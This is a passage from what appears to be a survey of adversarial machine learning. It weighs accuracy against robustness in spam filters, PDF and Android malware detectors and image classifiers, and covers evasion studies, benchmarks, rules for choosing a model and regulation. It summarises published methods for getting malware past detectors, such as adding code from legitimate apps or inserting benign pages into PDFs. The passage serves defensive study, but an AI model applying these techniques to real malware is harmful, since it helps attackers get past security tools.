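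Data with many features and few examples are the most likely to be separable. If each class centre lies one standard deviation from the midpoint, the limit for separability under Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formula is about 3.7 training examples per feature without an attack, and about 1.5 with an L2 attack budget of half a standard deviation. The largest filters in the 2014 spam test had 10,000 training emails for 20,000 words, or half an email per word, so their training data would be separable if email followed this model.

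On robustly separable data, support vector machines and logistic regression can eventually reach the same widest-margin direction, as Feng and Paudice's result implies, and they then have the same accuracy and the same robust accuracy. On other data, the two methods can differ, because both accuracies depend on the loss in Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formulas.

Adversarial training can also improve accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found this with neural networks trained on small samples of MNIST, and Globerson and Roweis had found a similar effect with 50 training emails. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones.

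Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, looked for a way to recover the accuracy that robust training loses because of limited data. In their method, robust self-training, the designer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to label a large number of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust classifier on both sets. The additional inputs keep the robust classifier close to the ordinary one where labelled data are sparse. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off completely for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, if the training labels contain no noise. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 under several kinds of attack.

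TRADES can also use unlabelled inputs, because its second term compares two outputs of the classifier and doesn't use the label. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Robust Alignment* that, for one model with normally distributed classes, the gap between ordinary and robust performance grows with the number of features d, and that on the order of √d unlabelled inputs can close it. With 10,000 features, √d is 100, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

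An email provider has plenty of unlabelled messages, so this remedy should be easy to try on a spam filter. However, the new labels would repeat the ordinary filter's mistakes, and spammers could influence the unlabelled messages just as they can influence the training data.

### Classes with a gap between them

Normally distributed classes always overlap, but if real classes don't, accuracy and security may be compatible. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest known example. If an attacker moves a known example by at most ε, the moved example is still closer to its original position than to any example of another class, so the classifier labels it correctly.

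Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images from different classes in common datasets differ by more than the changes usually allowed in an attack, enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. On this view, image classifiers lose accuracy when trained to resist attacks because the training methods are inadequate, not because the images make the loss unavoidable.

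The finding is consistent with the proofs for normally distributed data. Dobriban and colleagues point out that such classes are not separated, and that cutting off the overlapping parts to separate them would cause many errors on test data. The finding is also consistent with the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which an attacker can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The disagreement is about which description fits real data.

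A gap between known examples also shows only that some rule fits those examples robustly. That rule might do badly on new images, and the available data may not be enough for any training method to find a better one. A gap in pixel values is weak evidence about email, where a spammer who can change enough words can close any gap.

### What a restriction to linear models costs

Even with a gap between the classes and unlimited data, a classifier may be too simple to take advantage of them. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, asked what happens when the designer may choose any classifier at all. They measured how far the decision region of the most robust classifier lies from that of the most accurate one. Within any bounded part of the feature space, the distance is at most

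C√ε if the boundary of the most accurate classifier may have corners

Cε if that boundary is smooth

where C depends on the data but not on ε. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore cuts the limit to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the other.

These limits apply to distance, not error rates. But moving the boundary of the most accurate classifier slightly adds few errors, because both classes are almost equally likely near it. If the shift is proportional to ε, the added errors should be roughly proportional to ε². The example with a rarer class follows this pattern only for small budgets, because its threshold shifts by 0.69ε/(1 − ε), which grows faster than ε.

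Morris and colleagues contrast their result with work on simple classifiers and describe the conflict in Tsipras and colleagues as one among linear classifiers, but the proof by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues keep the data fixed and let the attacker's budget shrink, while the budget in the example constructed by Tsipras and colleagues is large enough to reverse all the weak features. The theorem of Morris and colleagues also requires smoothly spread data, and the example doesn't meet this requirement because its strong feature takes only two values.

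The theorem gives little practical help when there are many features. To reach the same limits with a finite training set, the number of examples has to grow like ε^(−cd), where ε is the budget, d is the number of features, and c is between 1.5 and 3. For ten features and a budget of 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ examples.

A construction by Nakkiran, which Morris and colleagues cite, is a better guide to the cost of staying linear. On his data, every linear classifier satisfies

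robust error + (natural error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. As a linear classifier's natural error approaches zero, its robust error must therefore approach 100%. Nakkiran concluded that the obstacle is the simplicity of the classifier.

For example, suppose that malicious files have either unusually few or unusually many objects, so x₁ is −1 for half of them, 1 for the other half, and 0 for harmless files. A minor property x₂ is 0.1 for malicious files and −0.1 for harmless ones. Both kinds of file are equally common, and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2.

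| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, using x₂ | 100% | 0% |
| Linear, flagging files with x₁ above 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| Nonlinear, flagging files with x₁ above 0.5 or below −0.5 | 100% | 100% |

No linear classifier exceeds 75% accuracy under attack, and one that makes no errors without an attack can reach at most 25% under attack. These limits come entirely from requiring a straight boundary. Adding the absolute value of x₁ as a feature lets a linear classifier get every file right, with or without an attack, so the designer doesn't need a neural network.

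A designer who must use a linear model, perhaps because it has to run on a phone, should therefore look at how the features represent the inputs before accepting a loss of accuracy. The two versions of PDFRate had nearly the same accuracy but very different security, which suggests that the representation can matter as much in practice as in the example.

Training a few more classifiers can help find the cause of a loss of accuracy. If a richer model with adversarial training has both higher accuracy and higher robust accuracy, the linear restriction is probably responsible, and new features may help. If the loss shrinks as the training set grows, the designer needs more data, labelled or not. If neither makes a difference, the classes probably overlap under the attack, and the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

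None of this rules out near-ties like the one in the 2014 spam test. When many words carry similar information, many sets of weights are almost equally accurate, and some of them are harder to exploit than others. The proofs that some loss is unavoidable compare the most accurate classifier with the most robust one, so they do not show that every gain in security reduces accuracy.

### Image classifiers by 2026

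On photographs, accuracy still falls sharply under attack. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 after it had been pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 85.0% without an attack and 43.6% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The table compares it with earlier networks tested on the same images with nearly the same limit on pixel changes.

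| Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, ordinary training | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training | 79.6% | 41.9% |
| Zhang, Xing and colleagues, TRADES with β = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| Zhang, Xing and colleagues, TRADES with β = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |
| Wang, Ding and Wang, adversarial training | 85.0% | 43.6% |

The 2026 figures come from a training run on a single graphics card, and a TRADES network had already done better in 2019. The networks also differ in size and design, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training method.

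The accuracy a network loses by being made secure is the difference between its accuracy on unaltered images and that of a similar network with ordinary training. The 41-point gap between the 2026 network's two accuracies doesn't measure this loss. For the networks of Tsipras and colleagues, the loss depended heavily on the budget. It was 12.6 points with a budget of 8 brightness levels but only 2.6 points with a budget of 2, where adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 69.9%.

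Some of this loss of accuracy is avoidable, because researchers keep finding ways to improve ordinary and robust accuracy at once. Wang, Ding and Wang updated only the roughly 5% of weights that responded most strongly to attacks during a trial run. Their method raised accuracy by 3.0 points and robust accuracy by 2.8 points compared with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

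Wang, Ye and colleagues found another inefficiency in ordinary adversarial training, which can sacrifice accuracy for almost no security. They identified the training images that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could push across the boundary. Weakening the simulated attacks on those images had almost no effect on the network's robustness but could improve its accuracy, while weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. Results like these show that earlier methods fell short of the best possible trade-off, but they do not show how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

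The robust accuracies in the table are also upper limits, because each comes from a simulated attack that may have missed a way to fool the network. When Zhang, Xing and colleagues ran their attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20, the robust accuracy of the TRADES network with β = 6 fell only from 56.6% to 56.4%. The extra steps test how thoroughly that kind of attack has searched, but a different kind might still fool the network more often.

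## 2013 to 2026: whether a security score holds against real attackers

A security score is reliable only if the simulated attack uses changes that a real attacker could make and searches for them at least as thoroughly as a real attacker would. Researchers checked this by altering working PDF files and apps, and some rankings of classifiers changed as a result.

### From a row of features to a working file

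Many simulated attacks in earlier tests changed only an input's features, the numbers that describe it to the classifier. For a spam filter, this is close to changing the email itself, because each feature represents a word. Software is harder to alter. Many different apps can share the same feature values, and some combinations of values match no working app, so an attacker who has worked out the ideal values still has to find a program that produces them.

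*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes four limits on an attacker who alters real files. A program must be able to make the changes automatically. The altered file must still do what the original did, and it should look ordinary to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

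Changes to real files also have side effects. To give a malicious app a feature that is common in legitimate apps, an attacker may have to copy in a whole piece of code, which brings its other features with it. For a linear classifier whose features are present or absent, the score changes by

the sum of w_i over every feature i that the new code has and the app lacks

Suppose an attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −0.25. The code that contains it brings in ten more features, seven with a weight of −0.1 and three with a weight of 0.1. The score falls by 0.65, even though no single feature could lower it by more than 0.25. If all ten had a weight of 0.1, the score would rise by 0.75 and the attack would backfire. A test on rows of features can therefore make a classifier look either more or less secure than it is.

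### Commercial obfuscation of Android malware

The 2017 experiments on Sec-SVM, the Android malware detector with bounded weights, included a test on real altered apps. Demontis and colleagues used about 1,500 malicious apps and versions of them obfuscated in seven ways by DexGuard, about 10,500 files in all. DexGuard is a commercial program that protects legitimate apps from people who want to study their code. Its mildest setting renames parts of the app, and its most invasive one encrypts most of the code.

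At a 1% false positive rate, detection of apps altered with DexGuard never fell below 90%. Two well-chosen feature changes had cut the standard support vector machine's detection rate to 60%. DexGuard changed far more of each app, but it was not designed to lower the detector's score, and it left the permissions and other manifest features mostly intact.

Obfuscation changed the ranking slightly in favour of Sec-SVM. On unaltered apps, the average of 50 support vector machines (SVMs) did best, followed by the standard SVM and then Sec-SVM. On obfuscated apps, Sec-SVM did about as well as the average, and the standard SVM typically did worse than both. Sec-SVM also did better than the standard SVM under the simulated worst-case attack, but by a much wider margin.

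The 90% may be somewhat optimistic, because some of the malware also appeared, without obfuscation, in the collection that supplied the training apps.

### Two PDF detectors and several rankings

Hidost's developers tested the PDF detector in 2013 against what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack", and the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

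In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) tested the same detector, the version of Hidost that Tong and colleagues call SL2013. They attacked it and an imitation of PDFRate with EvadeML, the file-altering program that Tong and colleagues later used. EvadeML had access to each detector's score but not its features or weights. The researchers used a sandbox to check that every successful variant still made the same network requests as the original.

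| | PDFRate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without an attack, of 1,384 malicious files | 1,378 | 502 |
| Evaded by EvadeML, of 500 files that both had caught | 500 | 500 |
| Average time to evade, per file | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Evaded by variants made for the other detector, of 500 | 388 | 2 |

EvadeML got all 500 files past Hidost, three times as fast as it had with PDFRate, although the developers' test had suggested that Hidost was almost immune to evasion. The results differ partly because EvadeML could delete content as well as add it. But 761 of the 2,859 variants that got past Hidost only added features, a kind of change its developers had believed it could withstand, so their attack had missed evasions that were already possible.

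Which detector is more secure depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who can query the detector under attack does slightly better against Hidost than against PDFRate. An attacker who has only a copy of the other detector gets 78% of the files past PDFRate but almost none past Hidost. The ranking of naive Bayes and logistic regression similarly depended on the spammer's access.

The detectors also performed very differently without an attack. Hidost had a reported accuracy above 99.9% on its developers' data but caught only 36% of these files. PDFRate caught nearly all of them, perhaps partly because its training files came from the same archive.

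Some of these attacks were easy even though they changed many features. In one case, EvadeML inserted several pages from a harmless document, which changed 25 of PDFRate's features at once. The font count, for example, rose from 0 to 70. The score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. Adding pages to a PDF is simple, but a simulation that allowed at most ten changed features would have ruled this attack out.

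### Real apps against Sec-SVM

Pierazzi and colleagues ran a similar test on Android apps. They trained a standard support vector machine and Sec-SVM on apps from 2017 and 2018, then altered malicious apps by adding pieces of legitimate ones. The added code never ran, so the malware should have behaved as before. The simulated attacker knew the weights of both detectors and had no fixed limit on how many features it could change.

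Every app that Pierazzi and colleagues successfully altered evaded the detector, whether that was the standard support vector machine (SVM) or Sec-SVM. Most of the alterations took less than 100 seconds. The attacker had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, so it still scored better on the measure its designers had used. But the apps altered to evade Sec-SVM were about as ordinary in size and other statistics as those altered to evade the standard SVM, so the additional features made little difference to the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting feature changes had overestimated Sec-SVM's security.

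Sec-SVM also missed more unaltered malware. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the standard SVM caught 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). The two classifiers were not compared at the same false positive rate, so these figures may overstate the gap. They still suggest a real trade-off on these apps, whereas the 2017 experiments had found almost no loss of accuracy. Against an attacker with this much knowledge and freedom, a designer who chose Sec-SVM would have detected less unaltered malware in exchange for very little added security.

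Despite this result, Sec-SVM may still be useful against weaker attackers. An attacker who can add any number of features will eventually evade most linear classifiers that have negative weights, so a test without a limit on added features cannot show which of them are harder to evade. Pierazzi and colleagues suggested monotonic classifiers, which ignore added signs of harmlessness, as a promising defence. They also planned to test the reverse attack, in which the attacker adds a small malicious part to a legitimate app.

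### Attacks that break the malware

The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the alteration software failed. Pierazzi and colleagues checked the remaining apps by installing and starting them on a simulated phone, a test that does not show whether the malicious part still works.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) examined ten published attacks on Android malware detectors. They found that six could not reliably produce apps that build correctly, and they could not verify the other four. They also rated how many of the altered apps still worked as intended. Three attacks, including that of Pierazzi and colleagues, rated low and two rated medium. The other five broke fewer apps, but they changed so few kinds of features that the researchers expected them to do little against varied detectors.

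A later attack makes smaller changes to apps and checks more strictly that they still work, by running the original and altered versions and comparing their logs and calls to the operating system. It evaded four detectors at high rates and cut detections on VirusTotal, a service that runs many commercial scanners, by roughly half. Attacks that keep apps working are therefore a real threat, but earlier reported success rates were too high. A designer who counts broken apps as successful evasions will underestimate a classifier's security and may reject a good candidate.

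### Why a weak attack flatters a model

A poor search has the opposite effect. Suppose a classifier catches all malware without an attack. Let v be the share of malicious files that some change within the budget would get past it, and let q be the share of those for which the simulated attack finds such a change. Then

measured detection under attack = 1 − qv

true detection under the worst attack = 1 − v

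| Classifier | Files that could evade it (v) | Share the attack finds (q) | Measured detection | True detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Nonlinear | 90% | 20% | 82% | 10% |

The worst attack on the linear classifier is known, so q is 100%. The designer would choose the nonlinear classifier because the attack works poorly on it, much as the first attack on neural networks worked poorly in the 2013 PDF experiments.

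The same thing happened with published defences for neural networks. Many attacks use the gradient, or slope, of the classifier's score to find inputs it gets wrong. Some defences make the gradient useless to these attacks, but the classifier still gets those inputs wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes new attacks for three forms of this problem, which circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

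A fair test therefore has to adapt the attack to each defence. Running the same standard attack on every candidate favours whichever one interferes with that attack. Each candidate also needs its own altered files, as filters A and B did. Files altered to evade PDFRate would have made Hidost look secure.

### A common benchmark for Android detectors

Until 2025, researchers usually tested Android malware detectors on different apps with different attacks, which made their results hard to compare. A competition that year, built on the ELSA-RAMD benchmark, gave all entrants the same data and rules. It had separate tracks for attacks on feature vectors, attacks on real apps, and changes in apps over time. Entries had to keep their false positive rate below 1% and could use only the kinds of features that Drebin extracts. The training data contained 1,461,078 of these features.

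The winner was DeepTrust, a chain of neural networks trained in different ways so that an altered app that fools one would be less likely to fool the others (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025, *DeepTrust*). Each app passes along the chain until a condition is met, and a single network then classifies it.

The other entrants included the original Drebin detector and Sec-SVM. DeepTrust's largest lead over the next-best entrant was 266% more malware detected under attacks on feature rows, and 217% more under attacks on real apps. If the next-best entrant detected 20% of the malware, for example, a 266% lead would mean that DeepTrust detected 73%. DeepTrust also detected the most unaltered malware, so choosing it over the other entrants involved no trade-off between detection and security.

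It is less clear whether DeepTrust would keep its lead against attackers who study it. In the feature-row track, the attacker knew the features, saw the scores and could send unlimited queries, but had limited knowledge of the model's design. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute DeepTrust's security partly to the chain hindering a step-by-step search. An attack designed around the chain might find changes that such a search misses, as happened with the ICLR defences. The competition supports DeepTrust's ranking under its own rules, but does not show how far an attacker could lower DeepTrust's detection rate.

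### Whether real attackers find the best attack

Simulated attackers may instead be more sophisticated than real ones. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no evidence of optimal attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public record of failures and harm involving AI.

They also obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

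In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winner was the last, so the number of queries was a poor measure of the human time each attack took.

Real classifiers are often part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and the first layers block attacks that rely on many queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, security practitioners have not prioritised defences against algorithmic attacks because real attackers use simpler tactics.

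*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see a detector's weights and usually can't query it, and its features constrain one another. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model are therefore more realistic than optimal ones.

If this is right, a designer may be giving up accuracy to resist a worst-case attack that rarely happens. The best answer is that a worst-case test gives an upper bound on the damage, not a forecast. The bound also covers simpler attackers, provided they stay within the same budget and the test has found the worst attack.

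Attackers can also do well without gradients. EvadeML used none, and neither did the spammers Lowd and Meek simulated. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, instead of using the gradient to choose which changes to try.

The evidence on real attackers is also limited. The phishing sample contained only pages that made the detector unsure, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. Victims may never learn how an attacker got past their defences. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

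A classifier with a better guaranteed worst case can still do worse in ordinary use, because it may miss more of the malware that unsophisticated attackers send. Designers therefore need to test classifiers against simple attacks as well as the worst one, especially when the more secure candidate is less accurate.

### Data that ages

Malware changes even when nobody is trying to evade a particular classifier. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that published results for Android malware detectors were commonly too high because the test data did not resemble real use. Some detectors had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. The F1 score combines precision, P, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall, R, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags:

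F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Splitting apps at random can inflate a detector's score, because the training set can include malware that appeared after some of the test apps, which a real detector could never have trained on. A chronological split avoids this by training on older apps and testing on newer ones. Pendlebury and colleagues built their evaluation program, TESSERACT, around such splits and used it to retest three published detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

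The other source of error is an unrealistic share of malware in the data. It can even reverse a ranking, as two invented detectors show:

| Detector | F1 if half the apps are malware | F1 if a tenth are malware |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, with a 3% false positive rate | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Catches 95%, with a 1% false positive rate | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The detectors behave identically in both columns, but precision is lower when there is less malware because false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged apps. Comparing detection at a fixed false positive rate avoids this problem, but it does not solve the problem of time.

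The 2014 spam test split its emails by order of arrival, but the 2017 test of Sec-SVM split its apps at random, so its finding that Sec-SVM lost almost no accuracy may not hold for newer malware. Pierazzi and colleagues also chose a random split, since with a chronological one they could not have told whether an app escaped detection because of their attack or because malware had changed. They noted that the relationship between these two causes was still unknown.

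Regular retraining helps a detector stay accurate, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the 2018 work, found that classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time. Two classifiers that score almost equally in one month may therefore be further apart six months later. SVM-CB, an entrant in the 2025 competition, addresses ageing by limiting the weights of features that are unstable over time, a method similar to Sec-SVM's.

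### What to vary before trusting a ranking

Tests on real files are slow. EvadeML took almost six days on one desktop computer to get 500 files past PDFRate, mostly because the sandbox ran so many variants. Pierazzi and colleagues needed about a month for their experiments, so they used only one split of the data. A practical approach is to compare many candidate classifiers using attacks on feature rows, then test the best few on working files.

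| What to vary | Simple test | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Obfuscation that ignores the detector | Queries to the detector, or full knowledge of its weights |
| What the attack changes | Rows of features | Working files, with a check that they still do their job |
| Search method | One standard attack | Several attacks, including one designed around the defence |
| Measure of effort | Number of changed features | Time, skill and failed attempts |
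| Test data | A random split | Files newer than the training data, with a realistic share of malware |

The designer should change one of these conditions at a time, so that if the ranking reverses, the cause is clear. If the same candidate stays ahead throughout, the ranking is probably safe to use. If the order changes, the designer has to find out which condition is closer to real use. For PDFRate and Hidost, that means finding out whether attackers can query the detector or obtain a copy of it.

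## 2015 to 2026: turning two scores into one choice

A designer with trustworthy test results still has two scores for each candidate and can put only one candidate into service. Researchers have used four rules to make that choice, and the rules can pick different winners from the same results. Take four invented malware detectors, each set to flag 1% of harmless files. (Models A and B here are not the spam filters A and B.)

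| Model | Malware caught without attack | Malware caught under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% |
| B | 97% | 80% |
| C | 97.6% | 50% |
| D | 96.5% | 70% |

### Four rules

A designer can rule out model D because B catches more malware both with and without an attack. One model beats another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) uses the standard name, the Pareto frontier, for the models that no other model beats. A designer can rule out the beaten models without deciding how much accuracy to trade for security, so this is a sensible first step. But it usually leaves several models, here A, B and C.

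Another rule is to cap the loss of accuracy and choose the most secure model within the cap. If the designer accepts a loss of up to one percentage point compared with A, the choice is B, but if the cap is half a point, the choice is C.

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) used this rule to choose settings for adversarial training. They varied the attack budget in training and the share of training images that they replaced with attacked versions. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ordinary training gave 99.3% accuracy and 0.4% robust accuracy. The most robust network in a search of 50 settings had 40.0% robust accuracy but only 70.9% accuracy. When they capped the loss of accuracy at 14 points, the search found a network with 85.6% accuracy, almost 15 points higher, and 38.3% robust accuracy, less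 than two points lower.

A cap on accuracy loss can fail in two ways. If it is very tight, every adversarially trained model may exceed it. A model can also meet the cap on one set of data and exceed it on another. On handwritten digits, Duesterwald and colleagues set a cap of 1.6 points, but the chosen network lost 1.8 points on the test images, probably because the search had applied the cap to a separate validation set. A designer with a firm limit should set the cap a little below it.

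The third rule adds the scores together and picks the model with the highest total:

accuracy + λ × security

The trade-off parameter λ sets how much a point of detection under attack is worth in points of detection without attack. If λ is 0.025, 40 points under attack are worth one point without attack, and A and B tie. B scores higher for any larger λ, and A for any smaller one.

The last rule replaces λ with a quantity that a designer can try to estimate, the share a of malicious inputs that attackers alter to get past the classifier. Model A misses 2% of malware without an attack and 60% under attack, while B misses 3% and 20%. Their expected errors on malware are

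A: (1 − a) × 2% + a × 60%

B: (1 − a) × 3% + a × 20%

B makes one point more errors on unaltered malware and 40 points fewer on altered malware. The two models break even when (1 − a) × 1 equals a × 40, so a is 1/41, or about 2.4%. B is the better choice once attackers alter more than one malicious file in 41. For any two models, the break-even share is

extra errors without attack / (extra errors without attack + errors avoided under attack)

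This calculation treats all missed malware as equally harmful. If an altered file did ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, perhaps because only skilled criminals alter their files, B would be the better choice once at least one file in 401 was altered.

The break-even share also depends on small differences that are hard to measure. If the designer tested each model on its own sample of 2,000 unaltered malicious files, the one-point gap between A and B would have a margin of error of about one point. The break-even share could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 4.7%. Testing both models on the same files usually narrows this range.

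If both scores are detection rates, minimising expected error is the same as maximising a weighted sum with λ = a/(1 − a), where a is the share of malicious inputs that attackers alter. A designer who sets λ to 0.5 is therefore acting as if attackers alter a third of all malicious inputs, and one who sets it to 0.01 is acting as if they alter about 1%.

### How researchers set λ

Zhang and colleagues set λ for adversarial feature selection by capping the loss in spam detection without attack at one percentage point, measured at a 1% false positive rate. Using cross-validation on the training emails, they tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and kept 0.5, the highest value that stayed within the cap. Their security term was a rescaled measure of how hard the classifier was to evade, not a detection rate, so a λ of 0.5 doesn't imply that spammers alter a third of their emails.

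For Sec-SVM, Demontis and colleagues set λ to only 0.01 to protect the detection rate when there is no attack. Their security term averaged the detection rate over attacks that made one change, two changes, and so on up to a maximum. This treats every attack strength as equally likely, so the average overstates security if real attackers nearly always make the maximum number of changes.

In the comparison of five penalties on weights, Demontis and colleagues tuned each support vector machine with a different sum:

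AUC + αE + βS

Here AUC covers the whole curve, not just false positive rates up to 10%. E is the evenness of the weights, and S is the share of weights that are zero. They set α and β to 0.1, except for spam, where they raised α to 0.2.

This sum contains no simulated attack, and evenness is an unreliable substitute for one. In the PDF test, using the evenness and sparsity that Russu reported, αE + βS is 0.100 for the infinity-norm machine, 0.098 for the octagonal one and 0.093 for the 1-norm one. These values are almost equal, although the infinity-norm machine was the most secure under attack. Nearly all of the 1-norm machine's bonus came from its zero weights. With α at 0.2, the values for spam are 0.196, 0.188 and 0.094. A designer who wants both security and a small model should therefore check how much α and β each add to the sum before running the search.

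### When the rules mislead

The expected-error rule treats the share of altered inputs as fixed, but attackers respond to the classifier they face. Suppose they alter 1% of their malware while B is in use. At that share, A would miss 2.6% of all malware and B 3.2%, so the designer might switch to A. Altered files would then get through 60% of the time instead of 20%, and attackers might start altering 5% of their malware. A would then miss 4.9%, more than the 3.2% B missed. For each model, the designer should estimate the share that attackers would alter once they had adapted to it.

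A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. In the example, no value of λ gives C the highest total. C beats A only if λ is above 0.04, but B already beats C when λ is above 0.02. On a graph of the two scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can never select such a point. A designer who caps the loss of accuracy at half a point would still choose C. When training a model takes seconds, it is better to train many, plot both scores and apply the cap to the plot.

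The third problem is using the same attacks to choose a model and to report how secure it is. The highest score is partly due to luck. If 100 models all have a true robust accuracy of 50% and the designer tests each on its own 1,000 attacked inputs, the best will score about 54%. The chosen settings may also suit only the attacks in the test, as in the 2006 experiments of Globerson and Roweis, who tuned their filter to the strength of the attack they tested. Testing the chosen model on new inputs corrects for luck, but the designer must also test it against different attacks to learn whether it is secure against them.

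### Tuning for both goals

The designer of a neural network fixes many settings before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction to the weights. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) measured how much these settings matter when the designer wants both accuracy and security. They tested 19,208 configurations on three image datasets, using about 50,000 hours of graphics card time.

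Mendes and colleagues put their networks through ordinary training and then adversarial training. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and momentum separately for each phase, instead of using the same settings in both, raised the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560. When the settings for the ordinary phase were already fixed, separate tuning cut the error without attack by up to 80% and the error under attack by up to 43%. The best configuration with separate settings reduced these errors by an average of 9% and 5% compared with the best configuration with shared settings. The networks that gained most used lower learning rates and smaller batches for adversarial training.

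To search for good settings automatically, the researchers minimised the sum of the two errors with equal weights. Equal weights suit a system in which half of all inputs are attacks, far more than most designers expect. To save time, the search tested many settings with weak attacks that take one step along the slope of the loss, and used the full 20-step attack less often. On ImageNet, the results with weak and strong attacks had a correlation above 95%, so the weak attacks predicted the strong attack's results well. On SVHN, the correlation for the one-step attack fell to as little as 53% with the larger attack budget. Including weak attacks made the search up to 2.1 times as fast, but the final choice of settings still needs to be tested with the strong attack.

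Both security figures in that study came from attackers who know the network, whereas Zimmer and Karame tuned image classifiers against two attackers who don't. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the altered image on substitute networks and sends it to the real classifier once. In a query attack, the attacker sends up to 500 altered versions to the real classifier and watches its output. The table shows the results for single networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

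| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Settings tuned for both attacks | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

A low learning rate made classifiers more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to the classifier's smoothness. A high learning rate tends to produce a smoother classifier, whose output changes only after a larger alteration to the input, so query attacks are harder. But the substitute models used to prepare transfer attacks are usually smooth too, and attacks transfer more easily between similar networks.

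Their search therefore scored each network on accuracy and on the lower of its two robust accuracies. From the 100 settings it tried, they chose the most robust one that lost no more than about five points of accuracy. The figures for the tuned network may be slightly optimistic, because the search used the same two attacks. Even so, adversarial training was much more secure at almost the same accuracy. Tuning's main advantage was that it took less computing time, since adversarial training could take up to 40 hours per model on a graphics card.

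### What official guidance requires

Neither American nor European guidance tells designers which rule to use. In NIST's 2025 terminology, Vassilev and colleagues warn that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to be less robust, and that those optimised for robustness may be less accurate. They leave each organisation to decide which property to prioritise, depending on the system and its use.

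Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it sets no numbers either. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working life. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must take suitable measures against attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A provider could satisfy Article 15 with any of the four rules, but would find it hard to justify a choice based on accuracy alone.

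These duties were due to apply to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Most of the classifiers studied in this field fall outside Article 15. Spam filters are not on the list of high-risk uses, the Act does not treat tools used only for cybersecurity as safety components, and it exempts biometric checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity.

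### Classifiers that guard language models

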